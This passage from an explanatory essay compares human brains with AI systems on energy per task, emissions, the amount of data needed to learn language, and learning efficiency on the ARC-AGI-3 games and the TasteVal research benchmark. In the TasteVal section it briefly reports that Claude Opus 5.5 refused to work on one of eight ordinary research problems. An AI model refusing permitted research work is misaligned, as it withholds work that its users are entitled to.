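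The companies behind the leading commercial agents haven't published energy measurements, so users make estimates from their own logs. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated that eight weeks of work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 watt-hours per request, with a range of 60 to 290. Much of the uncertainty comes from the energy used to re-read earlier text, which no company discloses. Couch, a heavy user who often runs two or three agents at once, made a similar estimate in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026).

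From these two analyses, Bahi derives 2,150 watt-hours for a developer's day with coding agents. A brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour day, about 13 times less. But a developer with several agents may get far more done than one working alone, so we can't tell from this which uses less energy for the same work. Other informal estimates are just as rough. They range from 50 to 500 watt-hours for an AI system to do a job that takes a person seven hours, and a brain's use over those seven hours, 140 watt-hours, is within that range.

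Smaller agents use much less energy. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a coding agent on consumer hardware that used about 3 watt-hours per failed task when it tried to fix real software bugs. A brain uses that much in nine minutes, and many such repairs take a programmer longer, but the agent's figure covers only attempts that didn't fix the bug. Reducing the energy per token doesn't always reduce the energy per task. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that storing parameters in only 4 bits usually reduced the energy per token, but the energy per completed task could be as much as 3.5 times higher because the agents sometimes needed more tokens to finish.

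### Seeing and moving

The brain probably still has a clear advantage on tasks that require watching, balancing, planning and reaching for things all at once. A person cooking in a busy kitchen does all of these with a brain that uses 20 watts. The evidence for this advantage is thin, and none of the 20 tasks in Bahi's database involves a robot or a self-driving car.

Some figures for recognising objects in pictures favour the brain, and others favour AI systems. Bahi's reference values, from a study that processed one picture at a time, are 28 joules to classify a picture and 155 joules to find the objects in it, or 280 and 1,550 watts at ten pictures a second. A more efficient system could need far less. The image-recognition model that Carlsmith cites takes about 10^10 FLOPs per picture. Even at a hundredth of a Rubin data centre's peak 8-bit efficiency, that is 0.14 joules per picture,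 or 1.4 watts at ten pictures a second. The brain therefore has no clear energy advantage in naming objects.

Understanding a changing scene well enough to act in it is much harder. A robot that runs a large general-purpose model on its own processor for this task has no other users' requests to batch with its own, and it can't wait for a batch to fill up. At the 9.8 to 33 joules per token that Yang and Armour measured for a single user, 20 watts is enough for only 0.6 to 2 tokens a second. Chung and colleagues found that models given both video and text used 1.3 to 15 times as much energy per token as models given text alone. In the smaller model they examined closely, the GPU was idle much of the time while another processor prepared the video.

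Smaller models on specialised chips use less power, but a fair comparison would need a model that can handle a kitchen as well as a cook does. If no machine can do that, there is no power figure to compare with the brain's 20 watts. The comparison excludes the energy used by muscles and motors because it goes into movement rather than thinking.

### Emissions per page and per picture

AI compares much better with people in studies of carbon emissions. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per picture.

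"The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans" bases a writer's emissions on the average American's 15 tonnes a year, or about 1.7 kilograms an hour. A 250-word page takes 50 minutes at Mark Twain's pace, which gives 1,400 grams. The figure is 180 grams for a writer in India and 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT response, including a share of training. For pictures, the paper divides the average price of a commission by illustrators' average hourly rate to get 3.2 hours of work, or 5,500 grams for an American. Its figure for the image generator Midjourney is 1.9 grams, based on a loose guess by the company's chief executive at how much computation a picture takes.

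This method is weak because it attributes the person's whole footprint to the task. The writer would cause nearly all of these emissions even if ChatGPT wrote the page. The ratios therefore don't measure how much carbon anyone would save by switching to AI.

AI still uses less energy on both tasks if we count only the brain, but the gap is smaller. A 20-watt brain uses about 17 watt-hours in the fifty minutes it takes to write a page, about 50 times the 0.34 watt-hours of a chatbot answer. An illustrator's brain uses 64 watt-hours in 3.2 hours, about 53 times Bahi's reference value of 1.2 watt-hours for an AI-generated picture. If we count only the extra watt the brain uses for hard thinking, the person still uses about two and a half times as much energy as AI on both tasks. Even without counting the person, Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that the writer's laptop emits 27 grams of CO2e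 while the page is being written, 12 times as much as ChatGPT.

All of this assumes that the AI's first attempt is good enough. The study attributes 30 grams of emissions to an American for the minute or so it takes to write a request and wait for the answer, about 15 times what the AI emits. After about 43 rounds of requests, total emissions match those of the person writing the page without AI. By this accounting, AI's advantage comes almost entirely from saving human time. Programming is harder to compare this way because a program has to work and failed attempts add to the total energy used, so the measurements of agents are a better guide for it.

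### Training energy

*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* cites an estimate that training one language model can use as much energy as five cars do over their lifetimes. The training energy per page can still be tiny if the model writes enough pages.

GPT-3, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, took 1,287 megawatt-hours to train, according to Tomlinson and colleagues. The table divides this energy among different numbers of 250-word pages and adds 0.34 watt-hours for writing each one. A brain uses about 16.7 watt-hours to write a page.

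| Pages written | Training energy per page | Total per page | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,287 Wh | 1,287 Wh | 77 times more |
| 10 million | 129 Wh | 129 Wh | 8 times more |
| 100 million | 12.9 Wh | 13.2 Wh | slightly less |
| 1 billion | 1.3 Wh | 1.6 Wh | 10 times less |
| 10 billion | 0.13 Wh | 0.47 Wh | 36 times less |

The model saves as much energy as its training used after about 79 million pages. Offsetting the 10-billion-watt-hour training run from the earlier example would take about 610 million pages, still less than a day's traffic for ChatGPT. Training energy can therefore determine whether a model with few users is more efficient than a brain, but it hardly matters for a popular chatbot that writes ordinary text.

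Training energy matters more where the brain and the AI system use similar amounts of energy. Yang and Armour cite a 2022 paper in which inference made up about three fifths of Google's machine-learning energy. If the rest was training, training adds about two thirds to the energy of each use. Including training and Google's factor of 1.7, the lowest-energy correct AIME answer rises from 1.5 to about 4.3 watt-hours, slightly more than the 4 watt-hours of the contestant with a perfect score.

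People also have to learn. If we count the whole body and the energy of growing up, an hour of an expert's work takes 370 watt-hours. Gemma and GLM need only about 43 and 122 watt-hours for each hour they save, even with two thirds added for training. The brain's narrow advantage in professional work therefore disappears once we count the person's whole body and the training on both sides. Whether we should is debatable, since people don't grow up just to work.

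The next table leaves out training on both sides.

| Task | Person | AI system | What the comparison counts | Which uses less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two three-digit numbers | 600 J | under 0.001 J | Brain; whole pocket calculator | Calculator |
| 250 words at speaking speed, model with many users | 1,500 J | about 130 J | Brain; GPUs | AI |
| 250 words at speaking speed, eight-GPU server with one user | 1,500 J | 4,900–16,500 J | Brain; GPUs | Brain |
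| Writing a 250-word page in 50 minutes | 16.7 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Brain; server and cooling | AI |
| A commercial illustration | 64 Wh | 1.2 Wh | Brain; server and cooling | AI |
| A graduate-level science question | 20 J per second | 4,625 J | Brain; GPUs, right and wrong answers | Brain, if it takes under 231 seconds |
| A correct AIME answer | 4–12 Wh | 1.5–50 Wh | Brain; GPUs | Depends on the model and the contestant |
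| An hour of expert work | 20 Wh | 26–73 Wh | Brain; server without cooling, failed runs included | Brain |
| An hour of expert work, with a laptop | 50 Wh | 26–73 Wh | Brain and laptop; server without cooling, failed runs included | Depends on the model |
| Continuous seeing and moving | 20 W | no matched measurement | Brain; processors, without muscles or motors | Probably the brain |

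## Why do people learn language from so much less data?

AI systems learn from more than 100,000 times as much language as people do. By comparison, the energy that a person and an AI system use for the same task usually differs by a factor of fifty or less, except in arithmetic.

Children hear a few million words a year, and researchers usually round the total by age 12 or 13 to 100 million. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the upper limit for speech at about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. Children who grow up around little speech may hear only a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week could have taken in 400 million words.

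Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used nearly the same amount for DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and Meta used 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Four tokens make up roughly three English words, so the 100 million words a child has encountered by age twelve are about 130 million tokens. These models were trained on 110,000 to 300,000 times as many. At a million words a month, a person would need more than 900,000 years to hear all of Llama 3.1's training data.

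This ratio doesn't yet measure sample efficiency, because the model and the child end up at different levels. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can draft a contract and write programs in dozens of languages, and few twelve-year-olds can do either. It also predicts the next word of a text better than people do. It used much of its training text to learn things that a child never learns. To measure the gap in language learning itself, researchers have to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and see how much it learns.

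### Models with a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on a limited amount of text. The main tracks allow either 100 million or 10 million words, and the organisers supply a collection that includes transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books. One kind of test measures how often the model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". Others check whether the model can identify when one sentence follows from another.

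*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reported that the first round's winning models scored higher overall than models trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn most of the grammar in these tests without that much text, but the winners went through the same text hundreds of times. The best entry in the 2024 round, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. The organisers found that scores in that round rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training. For 2025 they allowed at most ten passes through the text and added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with another model.

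These tests leave out much of what children do with language. Frank points out that even a child who has heard little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school. When he was writing, models trained on human amounts of text could at best continue a passage incoherently, and showed no in-context learning. In the same year, Eldan and Li got small models to write coherent English by training them on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with a restricted vocabulary. However, a much larger language model had written those stories, so a full count of the data would have to include that model's training text.

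The gap therefore looks small for grammar and very large for using language to reason about something new. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

### The other senses

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. A child sees and holds cups while hearing the word "cup", whereas a language model learns about cups mostly from the words that appear near "cup".

The AI researcher Yann LeCun put numbers on this argument in 2024. By his estimate, a four-year-old's eyes have already sent the brain more than fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes (80 bits) a second, which is probably too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured the signals of cells in guinea-pig retinas, and estimated from them that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through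 its million fibres, or 10 bits per fibre. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20%. A child is awake for about 2 × 10^8 seconds in 12 years, which gives

10^6 fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits. The retinas deliver 15 times as much, and the other senses might double that.

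If all these bits counted equally, the child would be the less efficient learner. But most of what a child sees in any second is the same as in the second before, and nobody knows how much of the rest helps with language. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, estimates all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits per token, the retinal estimate is 600 trillion tokens, thousands of times more. The two estimates differ too much for either to settle whether children or language models learn more efficiently.

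Blindness is a better test, because vision supplies at least half of the bits in these estimates, yet people born blind reach normal general intelligence and learn to speak fluently. The same argument is weaker when people apply it to deafblindness, because the best-known example, Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and children who are deafblind from birth often have other disabilities as well. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but that depends on who is around them. A deaf child whose parents sign may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

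If blind people can learn to speak fluently without visual data, the quantity of sensory data probably isn't what makes people efficient at learning language. But some sensory contact with the world may still matter, because a blind child can hold a cup while hearing people talk about it.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model could learn from a little of this contact. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that an Australian boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking hours. They trained a network from scratch to match 37,500 transcribed utterances with the video frames from the same moments. Given a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the recordings, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.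 CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67%. On pictures of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, the network trained on the boy's video scored 35%.

So a general learning method can pick up some first words from a small part of one child's experience. But the main test covered only 22 words and no grammar. There is also little sign so far that pictures reduce the number of words a model needs. In BabyLM's 2024 round, no entry in the track for models that learn from text and images together beat the organisers' baseline models.

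### What evolution could have supplied

Infants are born prepared to learn. Some of the researchers Frank cites think that people are born with basic knowledge of objects, agents and events, and others think that the brain's architecture lets infants acquire this knowledge very quickly.

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge people can inherit directly. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 0.75 gigabytes. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which assumes one byte per base pair. Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, and it has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. Olin-Ammentorp's estimate for the brain's long-term memory, 59 to 590 terabytes, is at least 78,000 times larger than the genome's 0.75 gigabytes. The genome therefore can't list synapse strengths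 the way a file lists a trained model's parameters.

But a short instruction can let a learner manage with much less data. Engineers often build image-recognition networks that apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. This takes a few lines of code, and it means the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. A genome of 0.75 gigabytes has room for many such instructions, including those for the brain's layout, how synapses change, and drives such as curiosity. Patel finds this the closest analogy, and mentions the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's view that the most important thing to evolve was the set of goals that learning in the brain aims at.

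Lee and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on data that contains no language can help it learn language later. They first trained a network on about 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns, each changing according to its own hidden rule. The network then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. Starting with the grid patterns also helped more than starting with ten times as much web text. The gain is tiny compared with a 100,000-fold difference in data, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce better preparation.

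Languages have also adapted to people. Christiansen and Chater argued in *Language as shaped by the brain* (2008) that a language survives only if children can learn it, so languages have come to fit the guesses children make about grammar. A network without the same tendencies would need more examples to learn the same grammar.

Patel objects that evolution can't explain why models need so much data even after pretraining. For each new skill, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides, and a model may attempt one practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice. But a pretrained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its input. Models seem inefficient mainly when they have to store a new skill in their parameters.

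### The size of the brain

Larger models learn more from each token. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and that the leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger than these models, which could partly explain why people need less data.

A scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, gives an idea of how much. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and fitted this formula to the results, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they built with its help:

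L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is never perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data.

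Training takes an amount of computation proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. This lowers the size term by α% and raises the data term by β%. At the best balance the two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can have a data term as large as this whole sum and still reach the same loss. If it needs D′ tokens to do so, then

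B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The infinitely large model needs 8.5 times less data under the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28). Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula and got α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which imply 7.1 times less data. Both results are close to Patel's figure of about 10. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so an infinitely large model would still need 160 to 200 billion, more than a thousand times what a twelve-year-old has heard. A model only 20 times larger than Chinchilla, like the brain in Patel's comparison, would need about 4 times less data.

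The saving is greater for a model that is small for the amount of text it learned from. Developers often train such models on purpose because they are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models may have had up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla balance recommends. For a model that far from the balance, the size term is 100^β times larger relative to the data term. The saving then rises to a factor of 140 to 180, which would still leave a gap of several hundredfold.

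All of this stretches the formula well beyond the evidence for it. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had at most about 16 billion parameters, and their training runs used billions of tokens, far more than the 130 million a child hears. Their models also saw each piece of text about once, while BabyLM's winners learned much more from a small collection by going through it many times. Most importantly, the constants describe one family of networks and one way of training them. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. If so, making today's models bigger won't close the gap, but a different learning method might.

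### Active and social learning

Children can also influence what they hear next by pointing at things and asking questions. Learners who can choose their data may need much less of it. For example, someone trying to find a secret number between 1 and 1,000 needs at most ten yes-or-no questions if they choose the questions well, but might need hundreds of guesses if they guess at random.

Frank lists this kind of interaction among the likely reasons for children's efficiency, along with the simpler speech adults use with them. Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Constructing language* that children learn actively, with all their senses and in the company of people who respond to them, while a language model passively processes text.

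Experiments provide good evidence that infants learn speech sounds better from a live person than from recordings. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) exposed nine-month-old American infants to Mandarin in 12 short sessions. Those who had played with a live Mandarin speaker could afterwards tell apart two Mandarin sounds that English doesn't distinguish. Infants who got the same material on video or as a sound recording showed no measurable learning.

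Children don't need much speech aimed at them to learn language. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) recorded ten young children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico and found that people spoke directly to them for less than five minutes an hour. The children still produced their first words and first word combinations at about the usual ages. They may have learned a good deal by listening to other people's conversations, which is closer to how a language model learns.

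Attempts to copy these conditions in machines haven't yet greatly reduced the amount of data they need. Many BabyLM entrants gave their models simple text first and harder text later, mostly with little benefit. Frank notes that human feedback probably explains why chatbots such as ChatGPT respond appropriately. But that feedback came after pretraining on an enormous amount of text, so it doesn't show that a model given feedback from the start could learn from less text.

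### Is the gap closing?

Training has become much more efficient, but mostly because developers have found better text. Patel and Han took one published model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOPs, better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would help a model most.

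These are gains in computation, so they don't directly measure how much data a model needs. Better filtering lets a model learn more from each token, but it does so by improving the data rather than the model's ability to learn. Even if the whole 3.7-fold gain in model design were a gain in sample efficiency, closing a 110,000-fold gap at the same pace would take more than 50 years.

The pace could be different for large models. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. But even 10^24 FLOPs is 100,000 times Patel and Han's budget, far outside the range they tested. They suspect that careful filtering matters less at that scale, and that better designs have been valuable mainly because they made such large training runs possible. Epoch AI's *The least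 understood driver of AI progress* says that most progress in software may have come from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that it has, but its author already saw signs that new designs and training methods were starting to contribute more.

Pretraining began improving much faster in 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code held out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

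Loss can fall without any improvement in sample efficiency. In the Chinchilla formula, it falls whenever a developer uses a larger model or more text, even if the model learns no more from each token than before. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and its post doesn't give the number of tokens each model was trained on. If the research included better learning methods, sample efficiency may well have improved, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

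The curve itself is also in doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison if the company didn't correct for it, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. The essay still considers the acceleration probably real. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on the same test, so at least one other company has reached a value close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

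Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a similar curve for Anthropic's models and notes that the measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but IT之家 reports that they scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index that Anthropic uses. Reinforcement learning produced much of that difference, and it takes a great many attempts per problem. To tell whether models are becoming more sample-efficient, outsiders would need to know how many tokens and attempts each one used to reach a given score, but the leading companies rarely publish either number.

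## Do people still learn unfamiliar tasks in fewer tries?

AI systems need far more text than children do to learn a language, but that gap doesn't show how many tries a trained model needs to learn something new. A trained model can still pick up new tasks through in-context learning, so the natural comparison is with an adult who is also new to the task. As recently as May 2026, people were far better than any AI system at a set of unfamiliar video games made for this comparison. By September, one system used about half as many actions as a typical person.

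### Games without instructions

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Mike Knoop founded with the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet thinks intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills, not in how many it already has.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine the rules the player has worked out so far.

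The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as pictures of keys or the colour green for "go". A player needs only what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the ideas that objects hold together as they move and that some objects pursue goals. The designers also checked that random key presses would almost never beat any level after the first.

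The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. About ten people tried each candidate game, once each, and half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. The foundation kept only games that at least two people had finished.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is true only of people as a group. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. The other 110 games, which the foundation keeps private for testing AI systems, are harder.

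The score depends on how many actions an AI system takes compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI uses a, the score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap a little above 100%. An AI that needs 100 actions where people need 10 therefore scores 1%, not 10%. The baseline was originally the second-best player's count, but a lucky guess could make that very low, so the foundation switched to the median among players who finished the level. Later levels carry more weight, an unfinished level scores zero, and the foundation stops the AI once it has used five times the human median. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between them.

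These rules make low scores hard to interpret. An AI that finished every level with five times as many actions as people would score 4%. One that matched people on the first of six levels in every game and then got stuck would score 1/21, or 4.8%. A score below 1% means the AI usually failed the introductory level or needed far too many actions to pass it.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Scores then rose quickly on the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, as the table shows.

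| Month in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Standard | 0.5% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Standard | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Reasoning preserved | 99.9% |

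ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why the May models did so badly. Most often, a model identified a key's effect but not its purpose. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 could turn and dip the bucket by its sixth move, but it never connected these moves with the pattern in the corner. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new model had finished five public games that no AI had beaten before.

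Part of the remaining problem was memory. In the standard setup, a model keeps its written replies between turns but loses the hidden reasoning behind them, so unless it writes good notes, it has to work out the game again each time. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described an alternative that keeps the reasoning and summarises older parts when the text gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is about three times Sol's earlier 13.3% on the public games, so the new score is probably also for those easier games and not directly comparable with the table.

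Chollet accepted such settings as fair because OpenAI hadn't developed them for this benchmark and offers them to all its customers. The settings arguably also make the comparison with people fairer, since a person remembers what they were thinking one move ago.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but with its reasoning preserved they were all between 96.7% and 99.9%. Most of Astra's errors in the standard setup therefore seem to come from losing its earlier reasoning rather than from an inability to work out the rules.

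With reasoning preserved and effort at its maximum, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to remain "a dividing line" between people and AI, because even an AI that could finish a game might need much more exploration. Action efficiency still separates people from programs that search by brute force.

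Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its plans in a shorthand similar to algebra. One note listed, in the required order, which mechanism to extend, which to retract and to what length.

The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage, because the human participants had good reason to save time but little reason to save actions. ARC Prize paid them for each game they finished and prompted them to stop after 20 minutes. They could press a key and find out in a second what it did, while Astra could write thousands of tokens before pressing the same key, and none of that thinking counted as an action. The comparison also favors the humans in one way, because the human median for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck there.

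ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games are small, their rules are fixed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Money and energy per game

Astra used few actions but a lot of computation. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize reported paying human participants a basic fee of $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. If people finish 42% of their games, as they did in the public set, each finished game costs about $35 in fees, about a tenth of Astra's cost.

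The difference in energy is much larger. Participants attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes. A 20-watt brain uses 12,000 joules (12 kilojoules) in that time. ARC Prize doesn't give Astra's energy use, but we can put limits on it if we assume that electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and that a fraction s of the price pays for electricity:

energy per game = $342 × s / ($0.10 per kWh) = 3,420 × s kWh

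If the whole price went on electricity, Astra would have used 3,420 kilowatt-hours per game, about a million times as much as the brain. Its actual use was certainly lower, since the price also covers chips, buildings and staff.

| Share of the price that pays for electricity | Astra's energy per game | Compared with the brain's 12 kJ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (upper limit) | 3,420 kWh | 1,000,000 times more |
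| 10% | 342 kWh | 100,000 times more |
| 1% | 34 kWh | 10,000 times more |
| 0.1% | 3.4 kWh | 1,000 times more |

For Astra to use as little energy as the brain, electricity would have to account for only a millionth of the price.

The number of tokens gives a rough check. Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, so $342 buys at most 6.8 million. The open-weight models that Chung and colleagues tested used about 0.66 joules per token on hard science questions. At that rate, 6.8 million tokens would take 4.5 million joules, about 375 times as much as the brain uses. Astra probably needs more energy per token than those models, so the true ratio is likely higher. Counting the person's whole body instead of just the brain would cut the ratio by a factor of five, which makes little difference to gaps this large.

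On the same games, the AI needs fewer actions and the brain needs far less energy. Which matters more depends on how much work each action takes. Needing fewer actions makes little difference when each one is a key press, but avoiding a single wasted experiment can save weeks of work.

### Designing experiments

AI research is a good place to look for the value of taking fewer actions, because experiments on models use expensive computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts on eight open-ended research problems, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Both groups only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single GPU.

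Efficiency here means how little of this computing time an expert or a model needs to reach a given result. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model reaches the same result in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of them from leading AI laboratories and universities, and paid each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts tried each problem, and Opus 5.5 was compared with the best attempt, so it was measured against the best of about three people rather than all 24. It refused to work on one of the eight problems, but its advantage is almost the same, 2.25, if the experts' results on that problem are also left out.

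Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. As in ARC-AGI-3, the model's thinking didn't count towards the limit, but here the model was cheaper even when Jaffe and Sherburn included the cost of that thinking. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to plan their experiments, so the comparison doesn't measure how well an expert and a model would do together.

The result is good evidence that a leading model can choose informative experiments, but only in research with quick feedback and easily checked results, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems of that kind. The advantage could also be quite small, since there were only eight problems and the confidence interval is wide. The estimate for Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, was 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so that model may not be ahead of the experts.

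Since December 2025, the computing efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

### What the learner already knows

Opus 5.5 had learned from a huge amount of text before it tried these problems, and the experts had trained for years. A learner's priors, meaning what it knows or assumes before it sees the new data, can affect the number of tries it needs more than its learning method does.

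*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey and colleagues, 2018) showed that people learn a new game quickly partly because they recognize familiar things in it. The researchers made a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and finds a key. People usually finished it in under two minutes without instructions. The researchers then changed how the game looked while keeping its underlying structure, so that a ladder, for example, no longer looked like one. When they hid enough of these familiar cues, people needed more than 20 minutes. A program that started with no knowledge of ladders or keys did about equally well on the original game and on a version with unfamiliar pictures.

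Much of people's speed at video games therefore comes from prior knowledge. A beginner who sees a ladder doesn't need to test whether it can be climbed. Comparing that person with a program that has never encountered a ladder mostly measures the difference in their experience.

ARC-AGI-3 relies only on core knowledge, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. An adult has handled objects for decades and may have played hundreds of video games, while a language model has been trained on text about more games than anyone could play.

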